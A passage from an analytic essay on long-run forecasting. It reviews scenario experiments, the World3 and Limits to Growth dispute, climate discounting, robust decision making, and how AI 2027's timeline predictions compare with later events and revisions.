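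Later experiments pointed to motivation as the cause. Making a pessimistic scenario more plausible did not increase its influence on people's predictions of when they would finish their own work, but people did take such scenarios into account when predicting when someone else would finish. A forecaster with a reputation or a business at stake might treat an unwelcome scenario about AI the same way, although these experiments involved only ordinary assignments.

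Adding scenarios can also make people overcorrect. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, cites work on "scenario dilution", in which a second scenario pushes forecasts based on the first too far in the opposite direction. The evidence therefore favours asking people to explain several plausible outcomes themselves and check that the probabilities add up, rather than giving them a matched pair of stories.

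### Imaginary societies with fixed facts

Arguments about the fairness of a society mix values with beliefs about how it works. Someone may oppose redistribution because they think hard work usually leads to wealth, while a supporter may think luck matters more. People can also adjust these beliefs to suit the policy they already prefer. To separate values from beliefs, Tetlock and the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell invented societies and told all participants the same facts about them. *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations* (Mitchell and Tetlock, 2009) reviews 15 years of these experiments.

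The first, which they published in 1993 with Mellers and Lisa Ordóñez, described three societies in which the correlation between effort and income was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each participant judged one of these societies as an outside observer with no stake in the result. They compared pairs of income distributions, some more equal and others richer on average, and chose the fairer of each pair.

When effort largely determined income, both liberals and conservatives accepted considerable inequality, as long as nobody fell below the poverty line. When effort mattered less, a majority of both groups chose distributions that did the most for the poorest. They disagreed most in the middle society, where liberals leaned towards equality and conservatives towards higher average income. Mitchell and Tetlock infer that disputes about social justice may come from different beliefs about how society rewards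 people as often as from different values.

Some disagreement remained in later experiments too. Conservatives objected more than liberals when redistribution to deserving people wasted money. Both groups were less willing to accept a distribution if reaching it meant taking income from people who already had it, even though the final incomes were the same. Two people could therefore agree about the incomes in a future society and still judge it differently because of how those incomes came about.

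In *An Empirical Inquiry into the Relation of Corrective Justice to Distributive Justice* (2006), Mitchell and Tetlock asked when a person who harms another should pay for the damage. Most participants thought that even a poor man should compensate a rich one in a society where neither had earned his position. Fewer agreed when the rich man belonged to a racial minority that held power through discrimination and the poor man to the majority it oppressed. In that society, if the poor man had caused the harm carelessly, most liberals and some conservatives thought he owed nothing. If he had stolen the rich man's watch, half of the liberals and more than half of the conservatives wanted him to pay.

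Fixing the facts led to broad agreement on some questions among Mitchell and Tetlock's participants, whereas the economists in the 2026 survey still disagreed widely about growth when they assumed the same AI progress. The economists were told what AI could do but had to forecast its effects on the economy themselves, while Mitchell and Tetlock's participants were told the effects, including everyone's income, and only had to judge them.

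Participants may also fail to accept the stated facts. In a later study by other researchers, assumptions about merit affected the judgements of white participants but not those of racial minorities. Mitchell and Tetlock suggest that people may find it hard to set aside their own experience of whether effort is rewarded. Judging a society from outside also differs from choosing to live in it. Ordóñez and Mellers found that most people rated societies that reward effort as fair but preferred to live in ones with high minimum incomes.

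Researchers could use the same design for a society of emulations. They could tell participants how many copies exist, what the copies earn and whether they suffer, then ask what humans owe them. People who still disagreed would at least know that they were not disagreeing about wages. But someone convinced that software cannot feel anything might ignore the statement that the copies suffer, just as some participants seem to have ignored what they read about merit.

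### Decades ahead

The tournament's gains may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead, because the most useful advice in the training depends on finding similar past cases. Forecasters can look up many such cases when the question is whether a leader will lose office within three months. When the question is how fast an economy of copyable workers would grow, they disagree about which historical period to compare it to, so they could all follow the training and still make very different forecasts.

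Researchers can score very long forecasts if they are patient. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions about national borders and nuclear power status that Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997, and that became fully resolvable only in 2022. Forecasters have a fair chance on these questions because borders and nuclear status change slowly and have known antecedents. Forecasts about a society of digital minds have neither advantage. A 25-year trial of scenarios that started now would report in the early 2050s. Kuhn and Sniezek's students made their 50-year forecasts in the 1990s, so researchers could score them in the 2040s if the students' answers still exist.

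Scenarios with a shorter horizon can be scored when their premise comes true. In December 2015, Wicke and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students to write scenarios for the six months after a hypothetical ban on Syrian refugees entering Turkey. The government made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the predictions in each student's first scenario. On average, 45% were accurate. This figure is hard to interpret because no comparison group made forecasts without scenarios, and because the predictions ranged from specific claims to safe ones, such as that other countries would help Syria.

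Few of these experimenters measured convergence. Phadnis and colleagues came close, because their experts judged the same investments before and after discussing the same set of scenarios. In the first workshop, the share of recommendations against an investment rose from 20% to 27%. But this share pools 16 investments, and the published figures do not show whether the experts agreed more about any one of them.

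The other results suggest that the number of scenarios matters. A single vivid scenario should bring readers closer together if it raises everyone's probability of the same future, and raises it most for those who had thought it unlikely. But they could easily converge on a probability that is too high, as Tetlock's experts might have done if he had shown them only one future for Canada. Readers given several scenarios may each pick the one that fits what they have already noticed, as Goodwin's students seem to have done. Two forecasters, one impressed by AI's progress in mathematics and the other by slow productivity growth, could then read the same scenarios and end up further apart.

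## Earlier long-run models and the disputes they entered

In 1972, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a computer simulation of the world up to 2100. In most of its runs, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then collapsed. Economists attacked the model at once, and the dispute has lasted more than fifty years. The dispute among climate economists is different, because many of them accept roughly the same model and disagree about its inputs.

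### How World3 works

The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials, sponsored the model that became known as World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) argued that politicians already rely on mental models of the future, whose assumptions nobody can check, whereas a written model would be "open to inspection and criticism by all". According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), Jay Forrester, the engineer who built the prototype, challenged critics to publish rival models in the same detail.

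World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. In *Computation and the Human Predicament*, Hayes (2012) describes rewriting the program line by line to understand it, and counts about 150 equations and more than 400 numbers. Only 12 of the equations track stocks, such as people or factories, and 21 track the flows that change them. Most of the complexity is in the remaining equations, which link the sectors.

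Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more equipment for building factories. Other loops slow growth. As the best mines run out, mining takes more capital, which leaves less for new factories. Pollution and hunger also shorten lives. These loops slow growth only after a delay. For example, population keeps rising for decades after conditions worsen because so many people are still young. The simulated world therefore overshoots its limits and falls back instead of levelling off.

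The team then relaxed the limits one at a time.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run: no major change, and enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and from 1975 a quarter as much new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
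| Constant population and capital, with much less resource use and pollution | No collapse |

Doubling the resources adds little time before they run out, because use grows exponentially. If use grows by 4% a year (an illustrative figure), a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 60 years, and one twice as large lasts 76.

Meadows and colleagues said the runs showed general patterns of behaviour rather than exact predictions, and left the vertical scales off their graphs. But they also made a very confident conditional forecast, writing that without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

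### What the critics disputed

At the launch in Washington, environmentalists welcomed the study as hard evidence, and economists dismissed it as a new version of Malthus, the English economist who had expected population to grow faster than the food supply. Hecox reports that very few of these early reactions came from people who had read the book carefully. Critics could not easily inspect the model because the full technical report did not appear for another two and a half years, although some received drafts.

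Hayes considers *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*. *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) recounts that the group objected to the model's statistical imprecision and argued that social and technical progress could overcome natural limits or keep delaying them. When the Sussex researchers added continuing technical progress to the sectors of the model that lacked it, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

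The difference lies in how each side represented technology. Meadows and colleagues tested large improvements that happen once. If pollution per unit of output falls once to a quarter of its level, 4% annual growth in output brings total pollution back to where it was in about 35 years, when output has doubled twice. If pollution per unit of output instead falls by 4% every year, the same growth does not raise total pollution. Meadows and colleagues left out a general technology variable because contraceptives, high-yield grains and oil rigs affect such different parts of the world system.

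The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's prototype in 1973 in a paper subtitled *Measurement Without Data*. Two decades later, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reproduced the pessimistic result in a much smaller model and then reversed it. Labour has an exponent of 0.6 in the production equation, capital 0.2, and land and natural resources 0.1 each. Population grows by 1% a year, and people use up 0.5% of the remaining resources each year. Living standards rise if technology improves faster than

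0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The first term reflects the fact that land and resources, with a combined exponent of 0.2, do not grow with the population. The second reflects the shrinking supply of resources. With no technical progress, living standards fall by about 0.3% a year and are a quarter lower after a century. With progress of 1% a year, the low end of the historical range for rich countries, they rise by 0.9% a year and are about two and a half times as high after a century.

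This reversal depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1. Nordhaus also showed that if it is below 1 and nobody finds ways to use resources more sparingly, the scarcest input eventually drags the economy down. He concluded that critics would be going too far if they called collapse impossible, and that the argument "is ultimately an empirical matter". The open questions were how fast technology improves and how easily other inputs can replace scarce ones, much as in current models of AI and growth.

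The two sides also disagreed about how much a model's parameter values mattered. Meadows and colleagues held that the feedback structure determined whether the world collapsed and that the parameter values mostly affected when. In Nordhaus's model, raising the rate of technical progress from 0.2% to 0.3% turns endless decline into endless growth. Both claims can be true of the models they describe. World3 had no parameter for continuing technical progress, so nobody could discover how much it mattered by varying the parameters World3 did have.

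Some of the argument was about definitions. The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, proposed stabilising industrial output at $350 per person a year and said this was about South Korea's level. Nordhaus put South Korea's output at $7,190 per person. Dennis Meadows replied that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but by Nordhaus's calculation it was still too low by a factor of 11. The model's variables did not match those in national accounts, so economists could not easily check them even after they had the equations.

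### Whether the two sides converged

Both sides changed their positions slightly. One early critic Hecox cites, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, pointed out that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. The 1992 version of World3 has lower birth rates, lower resource use per unit of output, and investment in pollution control, but its main run still ends in collapse.

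By the early 1990s, according to Nordhaus, environmental economists and economically minded environmentalists had come to think that any limits to growth were more likely to come from waste the planet cannot absorb, or from governments that fail to control it, than from a shortage of minerals. Robert Stavins, who commented on Nordhaus's paper, rejected World3's conclusions but accepted that overshoot and collapse can happen to living species. The passenger pigeon, for example, died out without hunters shooting every bird, because the species could not recover once its numbers fell below a critical level.

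The two camps partly agreed on which limits deserve attention, but agreed much less on whether growth has to end. Nordhaus estimated that resource and environmental constraints would slow growth in rich countries by about 0.3 percentage points a year until 2050, leaving output per person growing by about 1.3% a year. *Beyond the Limits* projected that industrial output per person would peak around 2010 and fall by 95% by 2100. Nobody recorded the two camps' forecasts before and after they studied each other's models, so there is no proper measure of how far their forecasts converged.

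Another commentator, Martin Weitzman, asked why such a large gap remained if the question was empirical. He suggested that ecologists generalise from seeing every species run into a limit, while economists generalise from two centuries of obstacles that people overcame. Weitzman thought papers like Nordhaus's might have brought the sides slightly closer. He also noted that nineteenth-century economists had expected growth to stop, and that economists might change their minds again.

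*World Models Resources and Environment* (1979) credits *The Limits to Growth* with encouraging other people to build rival global models, some of them intended mainly to prove it wrong.

### Fifty years of data

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared the original scenarios with data for 1970–2000 and found that the data best fitted the standard run. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used a later version of the model and found that the data fitted four scenarios closely. The best fits were the run with twice the resources, which ends in a steep collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a moderate decline. For several variables the scenarios diverge clearly only after 2020, so the data could not show which of the two the world was following.

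Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, compared the same version with similar data and found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the one with twice the resources (average errors of 0.33 and 0.35). The ranking therefore depends on how researchers measure the fit. The team then used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match the past 50 years. This reduced the error by 18%, but in the best-fitting version labour force participation is 102% and pollution takes over 110 years to do its damage instead of 20. An algorithm that can adjust 35 parameters can match a few smooth curves without finding the parameters' true values.

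These comparisons show that World3's projections for its first few decades were not absurd. They provide little evidence about who was right in 1972, because all the scenarios tested came from World3, and the critics also expected population, food and industry to grow through 2020. To support one side over the other, the data would have to cover years in which World3 predicts decline and the critics predict growth.

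In the recalibrated model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. But Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing is unreliable and that resources and pollution, the two most likely causes of collapse, are the hardest sectors to measure. They used fossil fuel consumption to represent all nonrenewable resources and carbon dioxide to represent all pollution. If industrial output is still growing in 2031, a defender could reasonably say that the model had the pattern right despite missing the date.

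The camps still disagree. ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* describes a review that found increasing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with a healthy planet. An article on the website Resilience argues that Nordhaus never understood complex systems and repeated the mistake in his work on climate change.

### The price of damage in a hundred years

In 1992, Nordhaus thought that a tax of more than $5–10 per ton of carbon would cost more than it was worth, when the European Community was proposing about $100. The best-known challenge to his position came in 2006 from the economist Nicholas Stern, whose review for the British government called for strong and immediate action. Much of the difference comes from the *discount rate*, which converts future costs into present ones. Both economists used the same formula:

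r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less each year simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and η measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. When people's consumption grows by *g* a year, the value of an additional dollar falls by about η × *g* a year, and adding δ gives *r*.

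Stern's values give a discount rate of 1.4%, and Nordhaus's give 5.5%. The table shows what $100 of damage in 100 years is worth today as the values change one at a time.

| Values used | Discount rate | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Stern: δ = 0.1%, η = 1, g = 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Raise δ to 1.5% | 2.8% | $6.30 |
| Also raise η to 2 | 4.1% | $1.80 |
| Also raise g to 2% (Nordhaus) | 5.5% | $0.47 |

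The economists' valuations differ by a factor of about 50, although they might agree completely on the damage. The three changes contribute about equally when made in this order, but changing *g* first would add only 0.7 points, because η multiplies it.

In his 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus ran his own climate model with Stern's approach to discounting, and the best carbon tax for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon. Readers could see that most of the policy dispute came from a few inputs, and what kind of disagreement each involved, whereas critics of World3 had needed to argue about hundreds of numbers and the structure connecting them.

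Future growth is a factual question, though nobody knows the answer yet. Someone who expects copyable workers to produce 15% growth for a century should hardly care about $100 of damage at the end of it, on either economist's view of η. The choice of δ depends mostly on values. Stern saw no moral reason to count people less because they are born later, and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. Otherwise, society might spend money on climate policy that would have left future generations richer if invested elsewhere.

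One argument is about what people ought to do and the other is about what they do, so neither refutes the other. Even economists who accept Stern's δ can reject his conclusion. Partha Dasgupta, for example, argued for a higher η, under which the present generation should sacrifice less for richer descendants.

Surveys later found more agreement than this exchange suggests. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman surveyed 2,160 economists, who recommended an average rate of about 4% for climate projects, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 specialists in long-run discounting. Their median rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters considered acceptable, and over 90% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's rate is within that range and Nordhaus's is well above it.

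The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind. The range from 1% to 3% is also wider than it looks, because $100 of damage in a century is worth $37 today at 1% and $5 at 3%. And people can accept the same rate without resolving the argument behind it. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) state their main finding in their title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

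### Whether emissions scenarios should have probabilities

Discounting requires an estimate of climate damage, which depends on future emissions. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely each was. Its next report gave a range of 1.4–5.8°C for warming by 2100, again without probabilities. This revived the dispute between scenario planners who assign probabilities and those who refuse to.

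The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that a government cannot decide how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C of warming without some idea of how likely it is. If the experts who wrote the scenarios will not estimate the likelihood, he argued, less qualified people will, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely. The same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper made that assumption in *Science* and calculated a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C.

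Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, which are impossible for the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, including choices they may make because of the scenarios. Assigning probabilities would make guesses about population, technology and politics look more precise than they are.

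Later events gave each side some support. Many researchers treated a newer high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although its designers had not presented it as the most likely future. Schneider had predicted this kind of misuse. But experts' probability estimates proved unstable. In 2018, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus used growth forecasts to estimate at least a 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. In 2021, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, because of changes in the energy sector.

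### Choosing a policy without agreeing on the odds

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a way around this problem, which they called *robust decision making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). People look for a policy that does reasonably well in almost any future that someone in the dispute takes seriously, rather than agreeing on a forecast and choosing the best policy for it.

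The analyst first asks all sides for their policies, uncertainties and measures of success. A computer then runs every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. For each future, the analyst calculates each policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that future. In this invented example, a government can cut emissions early or wait, and costs are percentages of income.

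| | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting early | 4 | 5 | 7 | |
| Cost of waiting | 1 | 4 | 15 | |
| Regret of cutting early | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Regret of waiting | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting is better in two of the three futures, but in the third it is worse by a much larger margin. The government should therefore cut early if it wants to minimize its largest possible regret.

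The next step is to find out where the leading policy fails, which in this case is when damage is mild. With thousands of futures, the analyst needs statistical tools to find what the failures have in common. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes one such method, *scenario discovery*. It starts with a proposed policy and defines a scenario as a set of futures in which that policy misses its goals. Shell's planners worked in the opposite order, starting with a story about the future and then asking what it meant for their plans.

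The analyst revises the policy and tests it again. Suppose the government starts with small cuts and speeds up only if measurements show serious damage. If this costs 2, 5 and 9 in the three futures, its regrets are 1, 1 and 2. Its largest regret is lower than that of either original policy, although it isn't the best policy in any of the three futures. In their study of growth and pollution over the century, Lempert, Popper and Bankes similarly favoured a policy that sets near-term targets and relaxes them if they cost too much.

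A revised policy can bring opponents closer without changing their forecasts. Suppose an optimist gives the three futures probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a pessimist gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. The optimist's average regret is 0.8 for waiting, 2.3 for cutting early and 1.1 for the flexible policy. The pessimist's figures are 5.6, 0.5 and 1.7. Each still prefers their original policy, but both would rather have the flexible one than the other side's first choice.

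### The RAND experiment

Lempert later helped test whether scenarios lead people to such policies. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and great uncertainty. All of them used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options. One version presented the uncertainty as alternative scenarios, and the other as forecasts with best-estimate probabilities.

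The scenario group and the forecast group explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. These strategies did well across the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the scenario group's greater attention to the worst cases.

This result is more encouraging than Goodwin's classroom experiment, in which scenarios made sales forecasts worse. The tasks were different, though. Goodwin's students had to predict a number, and a vivid worst case distracts people who are trying to predict an average. A fishery manager can choose well without knowing which future will come, and can use the worst case to avoid disaster.

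Whether the scenario group made better decisions depends on the standard. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Climate Systems Research's description of the project, shows that the researchers planned from the start to count a successful adaptive strategy as the right decision. Someone who trusted the best-estimate probabilities might instead accept a small risk of disaster for a better average result. Nordhaus argued in 1992 that defending against the worst case "will quickly bankrupt any imaginative government", and preferred to weigh each outcome by its likelihood. But he made exceptions for very large stakes, lopsided outcomes and irreversible processes, which would cover many long-run disputes. The experiment also did not test whether people who had disagreed moved closer to agreement.

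### How the disagreement returns

Robust decision making avoids relying on a single forecast, but someone still has to choose which futures to include in the table. Without the severe future, waiting has no regret. Adding a fourth future in which waiting costs 60 and cutting early costs 20 raises the largest regret of waiting from 8 to 40, however unlikely that future is. A sceptic could fairly object that someone won the argument just by adding a future to the table. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about World3, in which every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse. It argues that the choice of scenarios ranks ways of life while appearing only to forecast their results.

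Leaving out an extreme future because it is too unlikely requires a judgement about probability, which the method was supposed to postpone. An analyst can instead report how likely the severe future would have to be for cutting early to become the better policy. If moderate damage has a 20% chance, that threshold is about 24%. The optimist and the pessimist then only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 24%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. But the optimist's estimate of 10% and the pessimist's of 70% are still on opposite sides of the threshold.

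The costs in the table can also hide a disagreement about values. Suppose the 15 for waiting is the present value of damage a century away, discounted at Stern's rate. At Nordhaus's rate, the same damage would have a present value of about 0.3, and waiting would be the better policy even in the severe future.

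## The accuracy and influence of published AI scenarios

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' (2025) stated goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, whereas most organisations that publish scenarios insist that they are not making predictions. The scenario follows AI systems from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It gives specific dates and figures so that people can check years later who was right.

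### Writing a best guess

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and did it again. After finishing an ending in which companies and countries race towards superintelligence, they added a more hopeful branch in which development slows down. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of role-playing game) and comments from over 100 people.

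Lifland, one of AI 2027's five authors, describes the main trade-off between detail and likelihood in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks a specific future is worth working out even if it is unlikely. The team tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen.

The title of AI 2027 caused confusion. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, but by publication the team's medians were later. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is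 a 70% chance that superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2027.

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team objected that the newspapers had compared the year it once considered most likely with its new median forecasts. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than this comparison implied.

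### Grading the early predictions

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the team's own assessment of its predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. For example, the story had a leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion two months after publication, and OpenAI took about six months. The table includes some results from a later assessment.

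| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
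| China merges its main AI projects | By mid-2026 | No sign of it |

By averaging across categories of predictions, the team estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The team preferred the lower figure because 7 of the predictions concerned computing power, and they were less sure how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI. This is reasonable, but they made the choice after seeing the results.

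In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. By then it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a predicted gain of 13 points on SWE-bench, where the actual gain was 2.5. Some of the increase in the estimate may therefore come from this change in method.

A single figure for pace also represents every error as a delay. This is reasonable for revenue, which will probably reach the predicted level eventually, but not for the merger of China's AI projects, which may never happen, or for the closer race between US companies. The team graded such claims separately and judged the section on China to be mostly wrong.

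Outside assessments were sometimes more favorable. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress only about a month behind the scenario, while noting that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. Comparing the scenario with other forecasts is a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents, like the scenario, overestimated progress on SWE-bench (they expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%). They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so the scenario was closer on revenue. These few comparisons do not show whether writing a detailed scenario made the team more accurate.

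### The curve behind the date

The team also published a simple computer model of when AI would be able to take over programming. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the model's assumptions and code. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the criticism was about one curve, which represents the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The model allowed the time horizon to grow "superexponentially", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

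For illustration, suppose AI can do tasks that take a person an hour, and this length doubles every six months. Reaching tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires 11 doublings, which take five and a half years. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 11 doublings take less than three and a half years. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only five years, so this curve reaches infinity before the first curve reaches a working year. Both curves may fit a few years of past data about equally well.

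Lifland released an updated model that fixed some of the problems. The original had predicted a superhuman programmer in December 2028, but his own median estimate had been 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown faults.

By August 2026, the team had added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. On Kokotajlo's median estimates, AI made programmers twice as fast, the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and full automation would require a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

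All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, although the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen parameters to confirm its existing views. The forecasts changed substantially three months later.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher is a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

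| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Before METR's report in autumn 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model from less than three months earlier had put the chance of this below 4%. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

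METR's estimate is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also thought people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, based on what the companies had already said.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story. In the same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI was far behind the story. According to the original chart, AI should by now complete tasks that take a person months. Naam used data on work inside AI companies to estimate that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task length in the story was more than 100 times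 as long.

Some of this gap comes from comparing different tasks. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while specialists at an AI company may work up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* had warned of such a difference. But Naam also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the story predicted. METR was estimating a company's overall progress, which can speed up if the company delegates a huge number of short tasks. Anyone who wants to test the story has to decide in advance which of these measurements count.

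### Common ground with the sceptics

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. It argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between this view and that of *AI 2027*.

They nevertheless wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. The statement lists eleven points of agreement, several of which also show where the two sides still disagree.

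| Subject | Both sides agreed | They still disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could outscore experts on most existing tests within a few years | How far this shows that AI can do the real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether such faults will disappear within ten years |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether it will probably arrive within the next decade |
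| AI that automates AI research | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause an explosion or run into outside bottlenecks |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other safeguards could contain superhuman AI |

The differences in the right-hand column are large. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors' median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

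Nobody recorded both sides' forecasts before they talked, so the statement does not show that their views converged. The project grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They seem to have already agreed without knowing it. Cautious wording also made agreement easier, since people with very different forecasts can all accept that something is "possible".

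The two views overlap in the near term and differ mostly about later events, so *AI 2027*'s early successes are weak evidence against its rival. World3's fit to its first few decades was weak evidence for the same reason. The two groups said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

Some of the agreement lasted less than a year. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the agreed statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The agreement on policies such as independent audits and whistleblower protection may last longer, because both sides supported them whether or not AGI came soon.

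### From a prediction to a plan

The AI Futures Project released another long scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It describes what the team thinks *should* happen. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*AI 2040* describes in detail what governments could do, a question that *AI 2027* left mostly open. According to a footnote, world output in the scenario rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, despite negotiated limits on AI and robots. The median economist in the 2026 survey expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress. Accepting or disputing 70% growth does not commit a reader to a view on whether the plan is desirable or politically possible.

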